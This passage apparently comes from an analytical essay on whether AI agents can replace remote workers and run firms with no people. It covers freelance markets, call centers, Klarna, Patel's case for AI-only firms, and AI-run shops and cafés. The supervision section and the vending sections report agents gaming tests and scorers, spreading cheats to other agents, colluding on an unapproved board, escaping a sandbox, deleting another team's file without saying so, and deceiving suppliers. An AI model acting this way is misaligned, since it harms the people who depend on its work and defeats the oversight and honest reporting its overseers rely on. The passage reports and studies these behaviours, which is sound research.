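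Part of the 7.8% is automatic because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand fell by 7%, at least some of them had to fall too. The rise in the importance of price is stronger evidence because it goes against the general decline, but it is small. Two further tests point the same way. The advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank more in exposed work, and demand there shifted further toward cheaper freelancers. This fits an earlier study, summarized in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, in which the top performers lost the most work and pay.

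The fall in demand could be larger than 7%. The data leave out freelancers who closed their accounts, and those freelancers probably lost more work than the ones who stayed. The data also include only people who had at least one contract in 2022, so they can't be used to count newcomers who never won a first contract.

### Why AI projects have larger budgets

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a study of how freelance work is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that requests for AI have spread to a wider range of projects and that clients now combine tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same subcategory and month. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the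 first 90 days, but the advertised hourly rate was only 1.5% higher.

So the larger budgets probably pay mostly for more work. The figures come from different sets of contracts, but 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would cost about 43% more, not far from 52%.

None of this shows that AI made the projects larger. Within web development, a client who wants a chatbot connected to the company's database has a bigger project than one who wants a broken page fixed, and would pay more for it even if AI had no effect on what freelancers earn. Companies that ask for AI may also be richer or more ambitious. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare similar clients who have similar projects, some of whom started using AI for unrelated reasons.

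OpenAI, which sells AI, and Upwork, which sells access to freelancers, also both benefit from the message that AI creates more work. The figures could still be right, but the study's results on budgets and hours describe people who got AI projects and leave out those whose small projects disappeared.

### Changed work

AI lets people do small pieces of other people's jobs. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and classified 16.8% of the work-related ones as about tasks from another occupation. For example, a marketer can now fix a website without waiting for a developer. This helps the marketer, but the company may need one fewer developer as a result.

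In a follow-up study, OpenAI tracked about 6,200 workers from April to July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), the share of workers' AI use that went to tasks they had already tried from other occupations rose from 13.1% to 25.9%. Some of that rise is inevitable, because the longer the study runs, the more tasks count as already tried. Workers who did one of these tasks one month had a 23.6% chance of doing it again the next, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't, which is better evidence that the tasks become routine.

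Some freelancers now repair AI's work instead of doing the original job. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for such work rose 87% and that freelancers complain of low offers. A client whose article looks nearly finished may expect to pay little to fix it, even when rewriting it takes as long as starting again.

### Call centers

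Call centers are the closest real-world test of whether AI can replace a remote job, because the work is done entirely with a computer and a headset and companies have used chatbots for it for years. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

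By contrast, the industry association in the Philippines, one of the world's largest call center hubs, says outsourcing firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both reports can be right, because the association also counts firms that do other outsourced office work, such as bookkeeping, and companies in rich countries may have moved calls to Manila to save money. Offshoring can explain losses in the US alongside growth in the Philippines, but not, by itself, a fall in the world total.

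Even if AI caused the whole 5.3% fall, it may have done so without fully replacing any worker. In the trial mentioned earlier, customer service workers with an AI assistant completed 14% more tasks. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of customers with 12% fewer people (1/1.14 is about 0.88), so assistance alone could have caused a fall more than twice as large.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known company to have replaced customer service staff with AI and then partly reversed the decision. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing what Klarna considered the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna relied heavily on outsourcing companies for customer service, so it could reduce the number of agents without laying off its own employees.

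In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again, to work remotely with flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna kept using the assistant, though, and said in November 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The reversal was small compared with the reduction in Klarna's total workforce, which had shrunk from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900, largely because the company had stopped hiring and didn't replace most people who left.

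These are Klarna's own figures, and the company had a reason to impress investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this period. Two-thirds of chats can be much less than two-thirds of the work. For example, if the assistant handles the chats that would take a person five minutes and leaves the ones that take 20, it does only a third of the work, measured by time.

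### What replacement would look like in the data

If agents were replacing remote workers, employment in an occupation would fall among both experienced workers and beginners, while the amount of work done stayed the same or grew. The employers that used agents most would cut the most jobs, and the work would not have moved to contractors, other countries or colleagues with different job titles.

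AI has come closest to replacing remote workers in small writing and translation projects. Demand has fallen most where AI is most capable, and clients can get a similar text from a chatbot. For a freelancer who lived on $100 assignments, this means losing a livelihood. But most employees do much more than such assignments, and no data yet show agents replacing experienced employees across an occupation.

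The data lag behind the technology, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' original payroll data ended in July 2025, and the OpenAI–Upwork analysis of budgets and hours ended in April 2026. Neither covers autumn 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index roughly doubled.

Call centers are a good place to watch for a change. If global call center employment fell by much more than 12% while the number of customer requests held steady, the assistance measured in that trial would no longer be enough to explain the drop.

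## The argument that a firm made only of AI would outperform one staffed by people

The fourth premise is that a firm made only of agents is better organized than one that combines agents with people. The best-known case for it is Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Patel argues that AI workers have collective advantages that no human workforce can match, because a company can copy them, pool what they learn and direct them all from one central model.

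Most of these advantages are plausible, but a firm with human staff could get many of them too by using AI. The premise therefore depends on what a company gains by removing its last employees, which the essay covers in much less detail.

### What counts as an AI-only firm

An AI-only firm has no human managers. A one-person firm whose founder directs hundreds of agents is an AI-using firm with a very small staff, because the founder still decides what to sell and which results to trust.

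A firm still counts as AI-only if people own it but don't manage it. Shareholders who just collect dividends and vote once a year aren't managing it, but a board that approves every large contract is doing part of a manager's job. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the future, includes some borderline cases. Its first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, but they have human boards that act somewhat like managers, and they aren't very successful. Many later firms have AI managers but still employ people for tasks that suit them, so they aren't AI-only either.

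### Why firms exist and what managers do

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist when people could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has costs. The buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job, whereas an employee signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within limits. A firm grows until organizing one more piece of work internally costs as much as buying it outside. It eventually reaches that point because, as it grows, organizing work gets more expensive and the person in charge makes more mistakes.

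Patel uses this theory to predict much larger firms, because agents could make coordination inside them cheaper. But Coase pointed out in a footnote that an invention like the telephone can also make the market cheaper to use, and that firms shrink if market costs fall more than internal ones. Suppose arranging a translation costs a company $80 in-house and $100 on the market. If agents cut those costs to $20 and $10, the company should buy translations instead of producing them itself.

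*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains managers as specialists who handle the rare or difficult problems that workers pass to them, while workers learn to solve the common ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors in the 1920s, said of the job, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Sloan's remark comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which adds AI agents to Garicano's model. In the model, the most knowledgeable people benefit whether the agents know as much as ordinary workers or as much as specialists, because cheap agents take over the routine work. This suggests that the best firm still has people at the top as long as some people can solve problems that agents can't.

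It also suggests that keeping those people costs very little. If agents solve 95% of a company's problems and a person needs six minutes for each of the others, one person can handle 80 exceptions a day, enough for a company with 1,600 problems a day. At $400 a day, that person costs 25 cents per problem. If the agents improve to 99%, the same person is enough for 8,000 problems a day, at five cents each. As agents improve, an AI-only firm therefore saves less per problem by doing without the person. It needs some other advantage, such as not waiting for human decisions or making better ones.

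### How confident Patel is

Patel wrote that he was 25% sure the essay "roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work" and called it "shooting-the-shit". The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, so the 25% applies only if such AI exists. Someone who accepts Patel's figure and sees a 50% chance of such AI by 2030 should see a 12.5% chance that it will exist by then and firms made of it will work roughly as he describes.

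The figure applies to a detailed scenario, though, and AI-only firms might outcompete human ones even if half the details are wrong. The figure is also almost two years old.

### Copying a rare expert a thousand times

Companies spend years finding and training good people. Patel argues that if a worker is software, a company could run a million copies of its best engineer, with all the engineer's judgment and unwritten know-how. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. Because it would pay for the training only once, it could give the agent far deeper expertise than any person has time to acquire.

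Suppose an investment firm runs 1,000 copies of an agent that is as good as a rare expert at valuing companies for takeover. The thousandth copy is as useful as the first if there are 1,000 companies worth valuing, but if there are only 600, 400 copies would be idle.

The firm could put all 1,000 copies to work on a single takeover target worth $1 billion and average their estimates. The typical error of the average is

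error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the typical error of one copy, n is the number of copies, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that every copy makes the same mistake. The table assumes that one copy is typically wrong by $100 million.

| Copies | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Half shared (ρ = 0.5) | Mostly shared (ρ = 0.9) |
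|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10 | $32 million | $74 million | $95 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $71 million | $95 million |
| 1,000 | $3 million | $71 million | $95 million |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the thousandth copy reduces the typical error by about $35. Copies of one model had the same training, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated. If the expert always overvalues companies with charming founders, all 1,000 copies will too.

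Adding a person who is less accurate than the AI copies could still improve the firm's estimate more than adding hundreds of copies. If the person is typically wrong by $150 million, but for reasons unrelated to the copies' mistakes, giving the person's estimate 18% of the weight reduces the error from $71 million to $64 million. Going from ten copies to 1,000 reduces the error by less.

*The Turing Valley* (2024) models problem-solving as requiring two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a takeover requires a score of 0.8 in accounting and 0.7 in judging people. An AI agent that scores 0.9 and 0.4 fails, and so do all its copies. A person who scores 0.5 and 0.8 also fails, but the agent and the person can succeed together if they can combine what they know.

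An AI-only firm can try to avoid shared errors by buying models from several developers or training its copies on different material. If the agents then make different mistakes, the firm gets a second opinion without hiring anyone. The mistakes may still be similar, though, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Shared errors are also easier to notice and correct. If one of a bank's 100 loan officers misreads a rule, the bank may not notice for years. If 100 AI copies all misread it, the damage is 100 times as large, but the bank is more likely to notice and can fix every copy at once.

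A firm that uses AI but keeps human managers can copy its expert agents as easily as an all-AI firm can, but it can't copy its managers. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which could review every product plan. This would remove the limit on how many plans a chief executive can review, but it would also make shared errors more dangerous, because the manager reviewing a plan would have the same blind spots as the one who wrote it.

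### Passing on what one copy learns

When an experienced employee leaves, the replacement has to learn much of the job from scratch. Patel expects AI firms to avoid this by having a central model absorb what every copy learns, from customer conversations to engineering decisions, and share it with the other copies. It might do this through written summaries or by directly changing the numbers that determine the model's behavior.

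The main objection, which appears in Patel's own later writing, is that today's models don't learn on the job. Agents can leave notes for one another, but notes may not convey much of what makes an experienced worker good. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which tested how cheating spreads among agents, provides some indirect evidence for this. After seeing a teammate get away with cheating on one programming problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no teammate's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so the notes passed on less than a fifth of the effect.

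It was fortunate in that experiment that the notes conveyed so little, but good habits may be just as hard to write down. Plain facts, such as a client's deadline, are easy to pass on, but there could be too many of them. If each of 1,000 agents writes 700 tokens of notes a day, the firm accumulates about 255 million tokens in a year, and something has to decide which notes an agent should read before it calls a customer.

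Retraining could solve both problems. Ide and Talamàs note that AI learns from examples, so it can pick up know-how that nobody could write down as rules, and that a company can then apply that know-how on as many chips as it can afford. A firm that retrained its model every month on the work of all its agents would need to learn each lesson only once.

A firm that employs both people and AI agents could retrain its agents too, but it would have poorer records because its salespeople make promises over lunch and its managers settle disputes in the corridor. In an AI-only firm, nearly everything that happens leaves a written record. This is one of the few advantages in the essay that a company would gain specifically by removing people.

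### Running everything from one center

A chief executive sees a large company through filtered reports and dashboards. Patel expects a central AI to follow nearly everything the firm does and to direct the firm as "the product of a single mind". He thinks a company like Google could justify spending $100 billion a year on computing power for this AI, since one good strategic decision can be worth billions.

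The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic objection to central direction in 1945. He argued that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know, say, which truck is half empty today or who has spare stock during a shortage. Much of this knowledge changes before anyone could report it, and some of it, he wrote, "cannot enter into statistics". In Khaleej Times' *Would AI enabled communism work*, Daron Acemoglu concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with such knowledge.

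Hayek's objection to central planning was about whole economies, and every firm already does some central planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens the objection by turning local knowledge into data that a company can send to headquarters, and by letting headquarters process far more of that data. A shopkeeper used to know best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find out from sales records.

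They also model a café chain. Local managers who own their cafés have a good reason to study neighborhood tastes, because they keep some of the benefit even if they leave the chain. Central ownership weakens that incentive but improves coordination. If AI can transfer the managers' knowledge to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6, and it may be better at lower values too. If the knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better. An agent presumably needs no ownership stake to work hard, so the case for local control should be weaker in an AI-only firm. But most of the model's logic also applies to a chain with human managers,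 who would have less to decide.

A firm could afford to have a central AI read everything its agents write. If 10,000 agents each write a million tokens a day, reading all of it at Claude Fable 5.2's price costs $80,000 a day, or $8 per agent. But no current model can consider ten billion tokens at once, so the central AI would still have to rely on summaries, which can leave out important remarks.

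Patel can reply that copies of the central model would write those summaries and would have a good idea of what information it needs. The copies could also make local decisions with the same judgment as the central model, whereas a human executive who delegates has to rely on someone else's. This is a good answer to the part of Hayek's argument about decisions, but it doesn't help with facts that never reach any agent, such as a customer's private plan to switch suppliers.

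### Reproducing successful firms

Patel takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied, so a company can't even reliably preserve its own culture. An AI-only firm could copy its entire workforce and start again in another industry. Owners could keep the best versions, vary them slightly and repeat the process.

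It is hard to know which firms are good. If 1,000 equally good firms each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row by luck, and copying those 31 would be no better than copying any of the others. Real skill may also depend on circumstances, since a firm that is excellent at selling accounting software in a boom may fail at selling insurance in a recession.

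Exact copies make it easier to tell whether a firm succeeded through luck. If an owner starts the same firm in 20 cities and 18 of them succeed, luck is an unlikely explanation. No one can run that experiment with a human company, though franchises come close by copying written procedures. But if it takes a year to find out whether customers renew their contracts, ten rounds of selection still take ten years, however fast the agents work. Testing on simulated customers would be quicker, but it would select firms that are good at satisfying the simulation, and they may not be good at satisfying real customers.

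Patel accepts part of this objection. He argues that even a very efficient firm needs profits and losses as an outside check on its plans, and that a firm that grows too large may lose touch with its market, so he doesn't think it's inevitable that one giant firm will take over the economy.

### Why agents need supervision too

Employees sometimes pursue their own interests at the employer's expense, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Companies spend heavily on managers, bonuses and audits to limit it. Patel argues that the problem would disappear in an AI-only firm, because the agents would have no goal but the company's success. Tests of current agents give reasons to doubt this.

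On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

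| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences show that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so the problem may keep shrinking. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

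Some agents also misreport what they did. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A manager who relies on agents' own accounts of their work would miss much of this cheating.

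The shared learning that Patel hopes for could also spread cheating as well as good habits. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rules to pass, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

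How the agents were managed greatly affected how often they cheated. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Only four of 68 cheated in teams where agents weren't told this and couldn't see their teammates' work. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only two after a second warning. The choice of model mattered too. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the rates may be quite different in other work, such as accounting.

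Agents have already cooperated in cheating outside such experiments. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the same test also escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

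An employer has better tools for supervising agents than for supervising people. It can test an agent thousands of times before giving it a job, record everything it does and replace every copy if one turns out to be dishonest. An AI-only firm might therefore have less misconduct than a human one. But somebody has to design the tests and act on the results, and if agents do that too, the owners must trust those agents. Patel himself expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and management to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

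Keeping a few human supervisors would be fairly cheap. Suppose 1,000 agents each complete one task a day for $20 of computing, and ten people on $400 a day spend just under five minutes checking each task. The supervisors add $4,000 a day to a $20,000 computing bill. If the agents cheat on 0.8% of tasks and the supervisors catch every case, the supervisors pay for themselves when an undetected cheat would cost the firm more than $500 on average. If the agents cheat on 4.1% of tasks, the threshold falls to about $98. AI reviewers could do much of this checking for less where the rules are as clear as in Vaid's experiments, but they would find it harder to notice that a deleted file belonged to another team.

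## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

AI agents have managed an office snack shop, a boutique, a café and at least 15 online businesses. The snack shop began to make money after a bad start, but its customers worked for the AI company that hosted it. The businesses open to the general public have lost money so far. A few real companies earn a lot with very few employees or have automated much of their work, but people still make the important decisions.

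The most important details in each case are which decisions people still made and whether the business had to win customers from competitors. An agent that needs approval for every purchase hasn't replaced the owner, and a badly run shop can still make a profit if it has no competitors.

### Anthropic's snack shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

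Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly ordered a tungsten cube and others followed, it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

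It also claimed to be human for a night and the following morning. It said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. Anthropic never found out what triggered this.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), went much better. The business used newer models and better tools, including a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures one of the most effective changes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an AI-only firm because checklists are easy to copy.

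Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message to Claudius, it miscalculated the gap between its $15,000 revenue target and the $2,649.20 earned so far by about $64. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. One would expect the same weakness in a firm that fills its management with copies. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

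People still made or corrected many of the decisions. Claudius was given no way to pay for anything, so that it would always check with a person before buying. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans such deals. It tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organizers had to take the position back. Andon Labs' network of vending machines was small enough for its staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

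The shop faced little real competition. A staff refrigerator offered some of the same drinks for free, but many customers were buying partly for fun, and Anthropic admits that its employees had started to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when reporters at The Wall Street Journal got their own machine, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt. The agent makes money only when its customers are kind, so it isn't ready for the open market.

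### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, where no person can step in to help. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

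In another version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. The table combines the leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), in which those three models played four games against one another.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against the two others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not in these games |
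| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not in these games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Turning $500 into $15,515 without help is a big improvement on Claudius's first months. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs, which made the test, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times as much. That figure is not a human player's actual result, so it's a rough guide at best.

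General ability doesn't predict the scores well. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads its rivals on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, came only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from a paper about it, such as the fact that every product has a set price sensitivity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions may have made it more timid than it would be in a real business, or it may just be worse at purchasing. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, and as models get better at recognizing tests, simulations will become less useful for predicting how they would run a company.

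Some of the simulated profit came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The simulation scores only the balance after a year, so a lawsuit or a ruined reputation in the second year wouldn't affect the result. A real shop that treated its suppliers like this might do worse than the scores suggest.

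Competition reduced what the agents earned. GPT-6 Sol finished with 27% less than it made alone, and Opus 5.5 with 12% less. These three agents didn't collude, but other models have tried to. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. All the competitors in these games were agents, so the results rank the agents but don't show whether any of them could beat a person.

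### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, got $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna handles hiring, inventory, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

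KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote after 13 days that revenue was growing and that it had arranged to sell local artists' work and launched a book club, but it acknowledged that novelty brings people in only once.

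Five months after the opening, $60,000 was left. At $8,000 a month, that would last less than eight months, though some of the early spending was probably on one-time purchases. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and an odd mixture of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers for sale. Luna misheard the name of a soda over the telephone it uses to take orders.

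Andon Labs' café in Stockholm followed a similar course. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened it in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Andon Labs blamed these mistakes on Mona's limited memory, because past orders dropped out of the model's context window.

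The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported sales of over $5,700 by May, with less than $5,000 of the budget left, mostly because of one-time setup costs. By November the novelty seems to have worn off. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) found that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Cheaper AI wouldn't make the café profitable, because if a typical customer spends $10, fewer than ten sales bring in less than $100 a day, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full shift, let alone the rent.

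These are real businesses with plenty of rivals, but they aren't controlled experiments. Many cafés and boutiques run by people also lose money in their first year. A fair test would give a human manager the same budget and a similar location nearby. The worst failures, such as forgetting what is already on the shelf, look like weaknesses of the agents, but a lack of passing customers may have more to do with the location or the business idea.

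### Who was really in charge

In June, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson described these businesses as having no human decision-makers. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that AI could already run a vending machine company and was two years away from running something like Walmart and five from health care. He also warned that the danger to existing companies would come from new companies with no people.

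Accounts of how the shop is managed differ. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also mistakes an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and keeps asking him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager, especially when staff need time off. SFGate's reporter thought that people had to approve any decision Luna made.

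Luna needed help even to fire someone. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and someone had to remind it. The employees' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. At the café, an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the cash register and the technical side, though she rarely comes by, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

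The agents make many decisions that a manager would normally make, as Petersson says, but Andon Labs chose the kinds of business, signed the lease, supplied the money and carries the legal risk. The clerks also quietly correct the agent's mistakes, which nobody would do in an AI-only firm. The agents struggle when they have a lot to keep track of. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent one of them requests for a conference, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before. Lichtenberg reports that the supplies arrived just in time.

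### Fifteen online businesses

Cafés need buildings and baristas, so they are a poor test of the claim that AI-only firms will win in digital markets. Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is a much closer one. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses, put them online and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Their ideas include Translated by Tomorrow, Same Day Funeral Programs and, with Christmas approaching, Santa Picked Up.

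All 15 businesses on the page had lost money, between $18 and $503 each and $2,742 in total. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made 12 altogether. The agent behind Same Day Funeral Programs had spent the most for its two sales.

These results are early. A new business normally pays for its website and advertising before it has customers, and few people's first online shops succeed immediately either. Twelve sales are also far too few to show which model is the best entrepreneur. But the results do suggest that AI agents may struggle to find customers, which tests of professional work don't measure. In the Remote Labor Index, a client has already provided a brief and a budget. These agents could build a working shop, but they had to attract buyers themselves. An AI-only firm would have to do this well too, because making a product more cheaply doesn't help much if few people have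 heard of it.

More evidence should come soon. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want to hand businesses over to agents using Pion, the software it uses for its own experiments. Some of these businesses will presumably already have customers, which would make it easier to judge how well an agent manages a business separately from how well it chooses a business idea.

### Software companies staffed by agents

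In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, to test agents on a company's internal work rather than its sales. The firm had its own chat system, file storage and project tracker, and language models played the agents' colleagues. Agents attempted 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance, human resources and project management. The best one, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the record to about 30%.

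In one failure, an agent that couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system gave another user that colleague's name. Both scores are now out of date, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 70% of the newer simulated workdays mentioned earlier. TheAgentCompany also had no customers, and the researchers decided what each agent had to do, so even a perfect score would have shown only that agents could staff the company, not that they could run it.

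In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to a real start-up. He founded HurumoAI with agents as co-founders and employees, gave them names, email addresses and phone numbers, and recorded the results for the podcast *Shell Game*. The agents often made up achievements, which then went into their memory as facts. For example, the chief technology officer, an agent called Ash Roy, reported on user tests that had never happened.

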